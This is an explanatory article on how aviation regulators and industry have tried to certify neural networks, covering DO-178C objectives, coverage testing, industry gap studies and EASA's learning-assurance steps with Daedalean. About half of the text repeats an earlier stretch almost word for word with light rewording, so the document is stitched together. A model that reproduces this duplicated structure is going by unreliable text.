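# How Aviation Regulators Have Tried to Certify Neural Networks

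## How is aircraft software approved, and why does a neural network not fit?

In aircraft certification, a public authority checks that a design meets the safety rules before it may enter service. In the United States that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both have decades of experience with software, but only with programs that people write line by line to meet written requirements. A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure runs through examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close enough to the desired ones, so nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows.

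Manufacturers want to use neural networks for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Since the late 2010s, they and regulators have been trying to work out what evidence would justify approving one. Most of their difficulties come from how regulators approve ordinary software.

### Who approves what

A company that designs a new aircraft applies for a type certificate, which covers the whole design. Anyone who wants to modify an aircraft whose design is already approved, say by adding a camera-based landing aid, applies for a supplemental type certificate (STC). The maker of a single piece of equipment can also seek approval for it, separately from any aircraft, under a technical standard order (TSO), an FAA minimum performance standard for that kind of equipment. EASA issues its own European version of these standards. Equipment with a TSO approval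 still needs a further approval before it is installed. In every case the applicant produces the evidence, and the regulator decides whether it is good enough.

The central rule for systems on large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which has a European counterpart. It requires, in general terms, that equipment work in the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that a failure be rarer the worse its effect. The FAA's guidance on complying with the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines five grades of severity: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers work out what would happen if each function of a system stopped or went wrong, and grade the severity of the effect.

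Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, carried one out for a small system with a neural network that recognises, from electrical properties, what is plugged into a shared aircraft computer, in this case LED lights. Mistaking one colour of LED for another has no effect on safety. Reporting a healthy light as broken is minor, because a mechanic just comes early. Reporting a broken light as healthy is major. Detecting nothing at all is harmless in cabin lighting, because the emergency lights still work, but hazardous in the emergency lighting itself. Mistaking some other device for an LED and driving it as one is catastrophic, because it could cause a fire. The severity therefore depends on what the aircraft uses the network for, and hardly at all on how the network works inside.

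Each grade of failure has an allowed frequency. For a minor failure it is about one in a thousand flight hours, though applicants need not prove that figure, and for a catastrophic one it is about one in a billion. The one-in-a-billion limit dates back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British officials wanted all catastrophic failures taken together to be no likelier than one in ten million per flight hour. Checking every hazard against a combined limit proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred such failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The limit has not changed since. Meeting it is not enough, because no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

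### Why software has an assurance level and no failure rate

Records from test rigs and airline fleets show how often a hydraulic pump wears out. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it is present from the first day and can cause a failure whenever certain circumstances arise. Testing cannot establish the required failure rate either, because it would take around a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, cite a 1993 argument by Ricky Butler and George Finelli that testing alone cannot practically provide the confidence that life-critical software needs.

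Regulators therefore assign no failure rate to software. Safety engineers assess its contribution to hazards qualitatively, and the regulator checks how carefully it was developed. The hazard assessment yields an assurance level, a grade from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no safety effect) that determines how much evidence the developer must provide. Redman and colleagues point out the underlying assumption that if the developer has done the work for the assigned level, everyone may proceed as though no design error in the software will contribute to the hazard.

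Several standards divide up this work. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 covers the methods of safety assessment. Engineers use the two together to assign an assurance level to each function, and then to each piece of hardware or software that performs it. The level for each piece can depend on how much redundancy the design has. DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware, and DO-178C, published by the US standards body RTCA, covers software. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The first edition of the software standard appeared in 1982, and the committee finished the current one in November 2011, before deep learning was widely used in industry.

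DO-178C is a list of objectives. *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, gives the number of objectives for each assurance level. Some must be met "with independence", which means that the person who checks an item must not be the one who made it (Ansys, *What is DO-178C*).

| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Allowed frequency per flight hour | Assurance level | Objectives | With independence |
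|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 or rarer | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10,000,000 or rarer | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or rarer | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or rarer | D | 26 | 5 |
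| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

### How the objectives build confidence

DO-178C barely explains why its objectives are the right ones. The FAA paid two NASA researchers, Holloway and Graydon, to reconstruct the reasoning, which they set out as a chain of arguments in *Explicate '78* (2018). The main argument reduces safety to correctness. Safety engineers, working outside DO-178C, are supposed to have included everything needed for safety in the requirements they give the software team. If they have, software that meets its requirements is safe enough. Programmers who find they need a new requirement must send it to the safety engineers for review, because otherwise the software could behave in ways that no one had assessed.

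The developer then shows that the software is correct by refining the system requirements into code in small steps. System requirements lead to high-level software requirements. At assurance level C and above, these lead to low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. The next stages are the source code and the program that runs on the aircraft. Reviewers compare each stage with the one before. They also keep trace links in both directions, so that one can find the code that implements any requirement and the requirement that justifies any piece of code.

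Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the program those tests exercised. This measure is called structural coverage. At assurance level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, which means that every yes-or-no decision in the code must come out both ways during testing. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

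The number of objectives more than doubles from assurance level D to level C. Level D does not call for low-level requirements or structural coverage, which are two of the things a neural network cannot sensibly provide. A network whose failure would have only minor effects therefore faces far fewer obstacles than one whose failure could injure somebody.

Holloway and Graydon also found that for many groups of objectives, neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why meeting them is enough. This hardly matters for conventional software, because the method has a long service record. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to replace an objective, because they first have to guess what it was for.

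### What coverage catches, and what it misses

Take an invented requirement: when the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground and the landing gear is up, sound a warning. A programmer delivers this:

```
warning = off
if height < 500 and gear is up:
    warning = on
if speed < 60:
    warning = off
```

A tester working only from the requirement writes three tests, all at a normal approach speed of 130 knots. The warning should sound at 400 feet with the gear up, and stay silent at 900 feet with the gear up and at 400 feet with the gear down. All three tests pass, but the coverage tool shows that the last line never ran. The tests ran four of the five statements, or 80%, and the developer has to account for the fifth.

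Perhaps the programmer added it to keep the horn quiet during maintenance and told nobody. Then a broken speed sensor that reads zero would silence the warning on a real approach. Tests written from the requirement would not have found this, since the requirement does not involve speed. The coverage check revealed it because the unexplained behaviour was on its own line of code.

Now let a network do the same job. One unit is enough. Write *gear* as 1 for up and 0 for down, and let the unit compute

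score = max(0, 100 × gear − height/100 − 95)

with the warning sounding whenever the score is above zero. With the gear down the sum is always negative and the unit stays silent. With the gear up, the score is positive exactly when the height is under 500 feet. That is the right answer. But the numbers come from training, and suppose training ended at 97 instead of 95.

A test at 200 feet with the gear up gives a score of 100 − 2 − 97 = 1, and the warning sounds, as it should. That single test runs every line of the program, so statement coverage is 100%. In a second test at 900 feet, the sum is −6, so the score is zero and the unit correctly stays silent. The unit has now been both on and off, so even decision coverage is complete. Yet between 300 and 500 feet, the network gives no warning to a crew about to land with the gear up.

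Coverage would also have missed a programmer typing 300 for 500 in the ordinary routine, but a reviewer would have caught the error by comparing the line with the requirement. Coverage was only ever a supplement to people reading the code. In a network with one unit, a little algebra still recovers the 300. In one with hundreds of thousands of weights, nobody can do this, so coverage no longer has a review to supplement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, make the same point about full-size networks, where every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can yield 100% coverage.

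### What the industry studies found missing

Organised work on the problem began in 2018. EASA set up an internal AI task force that October, as Dubois reported in *EASA Releases Roadmap On Artificial Intelligence Use*. The same month, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 instructed the FAA to plan research on certifying new technologies. In the resulting plan, *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, the FAA concluded that existing software assurance practices did not account for learning from data. FAA engineers were taking part well before 2022, which is roughly when Bezzecchi and colleagues say the agency's formal engagement with machine learning began.

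They sat on the AFE 87 project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research cooperative based at Texas A&M University, along with staff from Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Honeywell, NASA, Thales and others. The team reviewed more than 150 papers and reported in 2020. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, or ER-022 at EUROCAE), better known by its subtitle, "Statement of Concerns", followed in April 2021. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE wrote it to check how well existing standards fit machine learning and to outline what a new standard would need. Most of the people behind both documents work for companies that would like to sell machine learning systems, which makes their pessimism about the existing rules more believable.

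The mismatch begins with requirements. Redman and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian or a car would be. No one can write it out, so in practice the training examples take its place. The AFE 87 team judged that a training set is not an adequate substitute, because it may be incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the network will meet. DO-178C treats safety as a matter of correctness, which means agreement with requirements, so without proper requirements there is no sound basis for judging the network correct. The Statement of Concerns lists the sufficiency of training data as a separate concern.

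Traceability fails for a related reason. An engineer can extract every weight and connection from a network, but these numbers do not describe what anyone intended, so no one can name the requirement that a given weight serves. Engineers therefore cannot show that the network has no unintended functions, which was the purpose of tracing code back to requirements. The AFE 87 report compares pruning, the removal of weights that contribute little to the output, with clearing dead code out of a conventional program. I think the difference in scale weakens this comparison. According to the report, developers can often prune more than 90% of a network with minimal effect on performance, whereas a conventional program with that much dead code would never reach a regulator.

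## How is aircraft software approved, and why does a neural network not fit?

Aircraft certification is the process by which a public authority checks that a design meets the safety rules before it may enter service. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both have decades of experience with software, but only with programs that people write line by line to meet written requirements. A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure runs through examples and adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close enough to the desired ones, so nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows.

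Manufacturers want to use neural networks for tasks that are hard to capture in hand-written rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Since the late 2010s, they and regulators have been trying to work out what evidence would justify approving one. Most of their difficulties come from how regulators approve ordinary software.

### Who approves what

A company that designs a new aircraft applies for a type certificate, which covers the whole design. Anyone who wants to modify an aircraft whose design is already approved, for example by adding a camera-based landing aid, applies for a supplemental type certificate (STC). An equipment maker can also seek approval for its product separately from any aircraft, under a technical standard order (TSO), which is an FAA minimum performance standard for that kind of equipment. EASA has its own European version. Installing TSO-approved equipment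 requires a further approval. In every case, the applicant produces the evidence and the regulator decides whether it is good enough.

The central rule for systems on large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which has a European counterpart. It requires equipment to work in the conditions the aircraft will meet, and the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer that failure has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on complying with the rule, defines five grades of severity: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers work out what would happen if each function of a system stopped or went wrong, and assign it a grade.

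Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, carried one out for a small system that contains a neural network. The network identifies devices plugged into a shared aircraft computer, in this case LED lights, from their electrical properties. Mistaking one colour of LED for another does not affect safety. Reporting a healthy light as broken is minor, because a mechanic comes early, while reporting a broken light as healthy is major. Detecting nothing at all is harmless in cabin lighting, because the emergency lights still work, but hazardous in the emergency lighting itself. Mistaking another device for an LED and driving it as one is catastrophic, because it could cause a fire. The severity therefore depends on what the aircraft uses the network for, and hardly at all on how the network works.

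Each grade has an allowed frequency, from about one failure per thousand flight hours for minor failures, which applicants need not prove, to about one per billion for catastrophic ones. The catastrophic limit dates back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British officials wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic failures to be no more than one in ten million per flight hour. Checking every hazard against a shared limit proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred such failure conditions and gave each an equal share (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹). The figure has not changed since. Applicants must also show that no single failure, however improbable, can lead to a catastrophe.

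### Why software has an assurance level and no failure rate

Records from test rigs and airline fleets show how often a hydraulic pump wears out. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it is there from the first day and shows up when the right circumstances arise. Testing cannot establish the required number either, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) cites a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli for the view that testing alone cannot practically provide the confidence safety-critical software needs.

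Regulators therefore assign no failure rate to software. Safety engineers assess its contribution to hazards qualitatively, and the regulator checks how carefully it was developed. The hazard assessment yields an assurance level, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no safety effect), which determines how much evidence the developer must provide. Redman and colleagues point out that this approach assumes that if the developer has done the work required for the assigned level, everyone may proceed as though no design error in the software will contribute to the hazard.

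Several standards cover this work. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 covers the methods of safety assessment. Engineers use the two together to assign an assurance level to each function, and then to each piece of hardware or software that performs it. The level for a piece of hardware or software can depend on how much redundancy the design has. DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware, and DO-178C covers software. DO-178C is published by the US standards body RTCA, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The first edition appeared in 1982, and the committee finished the current one in November 2011, before deep learning was widely used in industry.

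DO-178C is built around a list of objectives. *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, gives the number of objectives for each assurance level. Some objectives must be met "with independence". Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that this means the person who checks an item must not be the one who made it.

| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Allowed frequency per flight hour | Assurance level | Objectives | With independence |
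|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 or rarer | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10,000,000 or rarer | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or rarer | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or rarer | D | 26 | 5 |
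| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

### How the objectives build confidence

DO-178C barely explains why its objectives are the right ones. The FAA commissioned NASA to reconstruct the reasoning, and *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets it out as a chain of arguments. The main argument is that software is safe enough if it correctly meets its requirements. This assumes that safety engineers, working outside DO-178C, have already put everything that safety demands into the requirements they give the software team. When programmers find that they need a new requirement, they must send it to the safety engineers for review, since otherwise the software could acquire behaviour that no one had assessed.

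The developer shows that the software is correct by refining the system requirements into code in small steps. The developer first derives high-level software requirements from the system requirements. From assurance level C upwards, the next step is to derive low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. The source code is then written and compiled into the program that runs on the aircraft. Reviewers compare each stage with the one before. They also keep trace links in both directions, so that anyone can find the code that implements a requirement or the requirement that justifies a piece of code.

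Engineers also write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the program those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. At assurance level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, meaning that every yes-or-no decision in the code must come out both ways during testing. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

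The number of objectives more than doubles from assurance level D to level C. At level D, developers do not have to provide low-level requirements or structural coverage, two of the things they cannot sensibly provide for a neural network. A network whose failure would have only minor effects therefore faces far fewer obstacles than one whose failure could injure somebody.

Holloway and Graydon also found that for many groups of objectives, neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why meeting them is enough. This hardly matters for conventional software, because the method has a long service record, but anyone who wants to replace an objective with something else first has to guess what it was for.

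### What coverage catches, and what it misses

Take an invented requirement: when the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground and the landing gear is up, sound a warning. A programmer delivers this:

```
warning = off
if height < 500 and gear is up:
    warning = on
if speed < 60:
    warning = off
```

A tester working only from the requirement writes three tests, all at an approach speed of 130 knots. The warning should sound at 400 feet with the gear up, and stay silent at 900 feet with the gear up and at 400 feet with the gear down. All three tests pass, but the coverage tool shows that the last of the five statements never ran. Coverage is 80%, and the developer has to account for the statement that didn't run.

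Perhaps the programmer added it to keep the horn quiet during maintenance and told nobody. In that case, a broken speed sensor that reads zero would silence the warning on a real approach. The tester had no reason to try a low speed, since the requirement does not mention speed. Coverage exposed the problem because the unexplained behaviour had its own line of code.

Now let a network do the same job. One unit is enough. Write *gear* as 1 for up and 0 for down, and let the unit compute

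score = max(0, 100 × gear − height/100 − 95)

with the warning sounding whenever the score is above zero. With the gear down the sum is always negative and the unit stays silent. With the gear up, the score is positive exactly when the height is under 500 feet. That is the right answer. But the numbers come from training, and suppose training ended at 97 instead of 95.

A test at 200 feet with the gear up gives a score of 100 − 2 − 97 = 1, and the warning correctly sounds. That single test runs every line of the program, so statement coverage is already 100%. In a second test at 900 feet, the sum is −6, so the score is zero and the unit is correctly silent. The unit has now been both on and off, so even decision coverage is complete. Yet with the gear up, this network stays silent between 500 and 300 feet, so the crew loses the first 200 feet of its warning.

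Coverage would also miss a programmer typing 300 for 500 in the ordinary routine, but a reviewer would probably catch the error by comparing the line with the requirement. Coverage was only ever a backup to people reading the code. In a network with one unit, a reviewer can still recover the 300 with a little algebra. Nobody can do this in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, so only coverage is left. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) notes that every input to a deep network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can yield 100% coverage.

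### What the industry studies found missing

Organised work on the problem began in 2018. That October, EASA set up an internal task force on AI (Dubois, *EASA Releases Roadmap On Artificial Intelligence Use*). In the same month, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 instructed the FAA to plan research on certifying new technologies. In the resulting plan, *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, the FAA concluded that existing software assurance practices did not account for learning from data. FAA engineers were taking part in this work well before about 2022, when Bezzecchi and colleagues say the agency's formal engagement with machine learning began.

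They sat on the AFE 87 project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative at Texas A&M University, along with staff from Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Honeywell, NASA, Thales and others. The team reviewed more than 150 papers and reported in 2020. Many of its members work for companies that would like to sell systems that use neural networks, which makes their pessimism about the existing rules more believable. SAE International published a second study, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, in April 2021. It is better known by its subtitle, "Statement of Concerns", and is numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. A joint committee of the two organizations wrote it to check the existing standards against machine learning and to outline what a new one would need.

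The mismatch begins with requirements. Redman and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian or a car would be. No one can write it out in full, so in practice the training examples take its place. The AFE 87 team judged that a training set is not an adequate substitute because it may be incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the network will receive. If DO-178C turns the question of safety into one of correctness, and correctness means agreement with requirements, then this approach cannot work without proper requirements. The Statement of Concerns lists the sufficiency of training data as a separate problem.

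Traceability fails for a related reason. An engineer can extract every weight and connection from a network but cannot match a given weight to the requirement it serves. That also removes the usual way of showing that a program does nothing beyond its job. The AFE 87 report compares pruning, the removal of weights that contribute least to the output, to clearing dead code out of a conventional program. Developers can often prune more than 90% of a network with little loss of performance. The analogy is only partial, because dead code can never run, whereas a pruned weight made little difference on the available data but might have mattered on some rare input.

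Even a good neural network also gets some of its test data wrong, whereas developers of conventional software aim for a program with no known mistakes. An image network that is right 99.9% of the time and looks at one image per second will make 3.6 mistakes an hour, while the allowance for major failures is one in 100,000 hours. The comparison is crude, since one misread image may not make the whole system fail, and designers can compare successive images. But the gap is so wide that someone has to explain, with evidence, how the rest of the system closes it.

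Aircraft makers often run the same software on several independent computers so that a hardware fault in one does no harm. This redundancy works because they trust the software. It helps less with a neural network, because three copies of one network will all misread the same image in the same way. Redman and colleagues warn that replication strategies may have to change for this reason.

Robustness is the gap on which the AFE 87 team and Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree. The AFE 87 team doubted that even a network with fixed weights gives repeatable results, because no one fully understands its internal states. That seems confused, since a fixed calculation on the same machine gives the same answer each time, whether or not anyone understands it. Bezzecchi and colleagues are right that such outputs are not random. But they also claim that a network responds consistently to *similar* inputs.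 The AFE 87 report is more convincing on this point, because it describes networks that go wrong after changes to the input too slight for a person to notice. Fog, icing or a scratched lens can also change the input from real sensors.

The last gap arises because developers train networks on powerful computers, with software tools unsuitable for aircraft, then move them to a small avionics processor. If that processor stores the weights with fewer digits, for example, some outputs will shift. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn of such subtle discrepancies unless developers control the transfer rigorously. This gap looks the easiest to close, because engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

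The AFE 87 team concluded that the existing guidance is "necessary but insufficient". A network still runs as software on hardware, so DO-178C applies to the code and DO-254 to the chips, but neither covers the learned behaviour. The team expected the first approvals to go only to networks that finish learning before they enter service, and it recommended that any retrained version be certified again.

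### The regulators' tools for novel features

DO-178C is a means of compliance, a method the regulator accepts for showing that a rule has been met. It is not itself law, so none of this makes a neural network illegal on an aircraft. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes it as "an acceptable means of compliance", and the FAA recognises it too. But an applicant who chooses this route should meet every objective for the assigned assurance level. Redman and colleagues think that may be impossible for a network, and single out the objectives on low-level requirements, implementation, integration and verification. If so, the applicant has to propose another method and persuade the regulator that it serves as well.

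Regulators have long had procedures for such negotiations, because aircraft designers keep introducing new technology. The FAA uses an issue paper, a document that establishes how a novel feature in one project may be shown to comply with the rules. EASA's equivalent is the certification review item. When the rules contain no suitable requirement for a new feature, the authority can write a special condition, which is an extra requirement for that particular design.

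These tools let a project go ahead years before anyone agrees on a general standard. But each applies to only one case, so the next applicant may have to make many of the same arguments again, and an agreement with one authority does not bind the other. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, fear that paying for certification twice would make some of these systems too expensive to build.

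## What steps did EASA and Daedalean define for a trained network?

Certification review items only help once a company has applied, and by then the regulator needs some idea of what to require. EASA worked out much of this with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up founded in 2016 that was building camera-based flight systems around neural networks. Under two Innovation Partnership Contracts, agency staff and company engineers studied the technology together, with no promise of approval.

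### What the two projects produced

The first contract led to a report called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), published in March 2020. It dealt mostly with theoretical questions: what data a developer needs, whether a network will perform as well on new images as on the images it was trained on, and how to include a network in a safety assessment. It also introduced the W-shaped process, a sequence of development steps that EASA later used as the basis for its guidance. EASA described the report as a first major step but acknowledged that it relied on certain assumptions and a single use case, a landing aid.

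The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), covers topics the first project had left out, mainly how to move a network from the training computers to the aircraft. It also covers ways of explaining a network's outputs and examines the safety assessment in more detail. The report was first published in May 2021, and the 2024 version is an expanded reissue.

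EASA gained experience with a real product and used that experience in the first draft of its guidance. Daedalean gained a clearer idea of what to submit. Its chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, told Aviation Today that the company had "at least enough to file a real application for a real system". CoDANN II has thirteen authors, seven of whom worked for Daedalean, so the report is better read as a joint proposal than as an independent test of the method.

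Parts of both reports stayed confidential. The public versions contain 104 of the first report's 135 pages and, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), 113 of the second's 136. The cuts to CoDANN II include the fault tree analysis, which traces how failures of individual parts combine into a hazard, and the assurance levels given to each part. Outside readers can therefore see which failures would be dangerous but cannot check whether the design makes them rare enough.

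### From a V to a W

Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the aircraft to those for each part, and the right side runs up through tests of the parts, the systems and finally the aircraft. EASA and Daedalean extended the V to a W for neural networks, because developers in effect build a network twice. They first train a model on powerful computers and test it. They then turn it into an inference model, the frozen version that runs on the aircraft, and test that too.

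| Step | Evidence the developer produces | Errors it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain | Reviewed list of functions, conditions and performance targets | A condition nobody thought of |
| Data management | Data sets, with records of their origin, labelling and checks | Missing cases, wrong labels, overlap between training and test data |
| Learning process management | Written plan for the type of network, training method and acceptance limits | Targets chosen to suit the results |
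| Model training | Trained network and training records | A network that never learned the task, or only memorised examples |
| Learning process verification | Results on the test set and an analysis of failures | Poor performance on new data |
| Model implementation | Inference model and a record of every change | Altered behaviour after conversion or compression |
| Inference model verification and integration | Accuracy, timing and memory use on the aircraft's processor | Differences between computers, answers that arrive too late |
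| Independent data and learning verification | Second check of the data and how the team used them | Gaps in the data, a network that learned the wrong cue |
| Requirements verification | Tests of the complete system | Parts that work alone but not together |

The older standards still cover the system and its ordinary software. The added steps, which EASA calls learning assurance, apply to the machine-learning constituent, meaning the model or models plus the data processing they need. These steps are meant to give confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the network handles new or slightly disturbed inputs.

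EASA then turned the steps into numbered objectives. It opened a draft for comment in April 2021, published the first issue of its concept paper that December, and later expanded it into Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The letters before each objective's number indicate the step: DA for planning and requirements, DM for data management, LM for learning management and IMP for implementation. For many objectives, EASA suggests "anticipated" means of compliance that an applicant might use. Issue 02 is not definitive guidance. A proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 2026, adds further techniques such as reinforcement learning.

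CoDANN II uses a detector for other aircraft as its example. Existing collision-avoidance equipment relies on devices in the other aircraft, so it can miss one that does not carry them. Daedalean's system has a camera on the nose that takes 12-megapixel images. Ordinary software masks out any part of the aircraft itself, normalises the colours and cuts the image into about fifty tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. In each tile, the network draws a box around anything it classifies as an aircraft and gives it a category (aeroplane, helicopter, drone) and a confidence between 0 and 1. A tracker, also ordinary software, links the boxes from one image to the next. It can discard a box that appears in only one image, and keep following an aircraft that the network briefly misses.

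### Writing down where the network must work

The requirements are based on the hazards a detector failure could create. Cima and colleagues assess the detector in two roles, advising a pilot and detecting traffic for an aircraft that flies itself. In the piloted aircraft, the effect is minor if the detector stops working and warns the pilot. If it stops without warning, the effect is major, or hazardous when another aircraft is on a collision course. In the self-flying aircraft, a failure without warning is catastrophic when another aircraft is on a collision course. The ratings for the piloted aircraft assume that crews will look out for traffic as carefully as they did before they had the detector, which no work on the network can establish.

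EASA next asks for two lists of operating conditions. The operational domain lists the conditions in which the whole system must work. The operational design domain lists those in which the machine-learning constituent must work, and it needs more detail because an image also depends on things like brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the operational design domain and traces them to any corresponding parameters in the operational domain. A parameter's range may be narrower than in the operational domain, for instance if the network only performs well in clear weather. Occasionally it may be wider, because more extreme examples can improve training. A range can also depend on another parameter. For example, the range of acceptable hours might be shorter when the aircraft flies towards the sun.

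For the detector, a developer could start from the operating conditions in CoDANN II. The right-hand column below gives an example of what each condition would mean for the data.

| Parameter | Range | What the images would have to include |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | One hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset | Low sun in the morning and evening |
| Height | 300 feet above ground to at least 15,000 feet | Towns, fields and water from low down, haze from high up |
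| Pitch | 30° down to 30° up | Views filled with ground or with sky |
| Roll | Up to 60° either way | Steeply tilted horizons |
| Distance to other aircraft | 10 metres or more | Aircraft that fill a tile and aircraft a few pixels wide |
| Brightness, contrast, blur | For the developer to set | Dark helicopters over dark forest, vibration |

EASA does not prescribe a method for writing such a list. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, supply one. Most of them work at the German Aerospace Center. Their procedure has five steps, each of which feeds the next:

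1. Describe the present system, why it should change, the proposed system, who does which task, and some scenarios of use. At least one scenario should put the system outside its intended conditions, to show what happens then.
2. Write the operational domain as a table of conditions.
3. Break the system into functions and identify which ones will use machine learning.
4. Derive the operational design domain for those functions. Each parameter gets a range and also a distribution, that is, how often the network should expect each value.
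5. Use the result to decide which inputs the network needs.

The distribution in step 4 is easy to forget, but without it the data team would know only that altitudes range from 300 to 15,000 feet, not whether to collect most of its images at 1,000 feet or at 10,000.

Werner and colleagues tried the procedure on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice. They produced a more detailed operational design domain than earlier ones for the same task. The added detail is useful but does not prove that the description is complete. The inputs of such a system are also quantities like distance and speed, whose ranges are easy to specify. Images are harder to specify because, as EASA concedes, nobody can codify every possible background.

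Experts in both the aircraft system and the network then review the list. If a later step produces a new requirement, the developer must send it to the safety engineers, as under DO-178C.

### Collecting, labelling and splitting the data

Before collecting images, the applicant sets data quality requirements under objective DA-04. These include requirements for the data's origin and accuracy, labelling, and protection against corruption in storage. The applicant then collects images that match the operational design domain (DM-01). Flying within ten metres of another aircraft to photograph it is dangerous, so some of these images will probably be synthetic. EASA allows synthetic images and altered copies of real ones, such as flipped or cropped versions.

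For this kind of training, someone must label each image, here by drawing a box around every aircraft. Labelling mistakes are unusually hard to find later. If the labellers tend to overlook distant aircraft, the network learns to overlook them too, and a test set labelled by the same people will count those misses as correct. One picture in CoDANN II contains a helicopter that occupies a single pixel. It is better for the labelling rules to settle whether the right answer for that picture is "helicopter" or "nothing" than to leave the decision to each labeller. Objective DM-02 requires a check of the labels against the quality requirements.

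Under DM-07, the applicant verifies the data throughout. Two of the checks are for completeness (the data cover all the conditions) and representativeness (they cover them in the right proportions). To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing each parameter of the operational design domain into intervals, which produces a grid of cells, and counting the examples in each cell. But the grid grows fast. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million cells. At one image per second, putting one image in each cell would take about 278 hours of flying, even if every image landed in a new cell. In practice, most images would fall in the cells for ordinary cruising on a clear day.

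The grid also leaves out anything that has no parameter, such as the pattern of fields behind an aircraft, so EASA mentions statistical methods as well. One reduces the images to points on a two- or three-dimensional plot, where an empty area may reveal a missing kind of scene. Another uses a separate program that should accept data sets from the intended conditions and reject others. One of the three tasks in the research project MLEAP, on which EASA has reported, dealt with these questions. EASA concluded from its findings that judging completeness takes case-by-case work and, usually, a lot of expert judgement. DM-07 is therefore one of the more subjective parts of the process, and two competent teams could disagree about whether the same data set passes.

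Under Objective DM-06, the developer splits the data into three sets. The developer uses the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between candidate networks, and the test set to verify the chosen network, first after training and again on the aircraft's hardware. If developers kept trying new versions on the test set until one passed, that version might have passed only by luck on those particular images. Cima and colleagues correct wording in the first CoDANN report that could have suggested that the test set plays a part in training.

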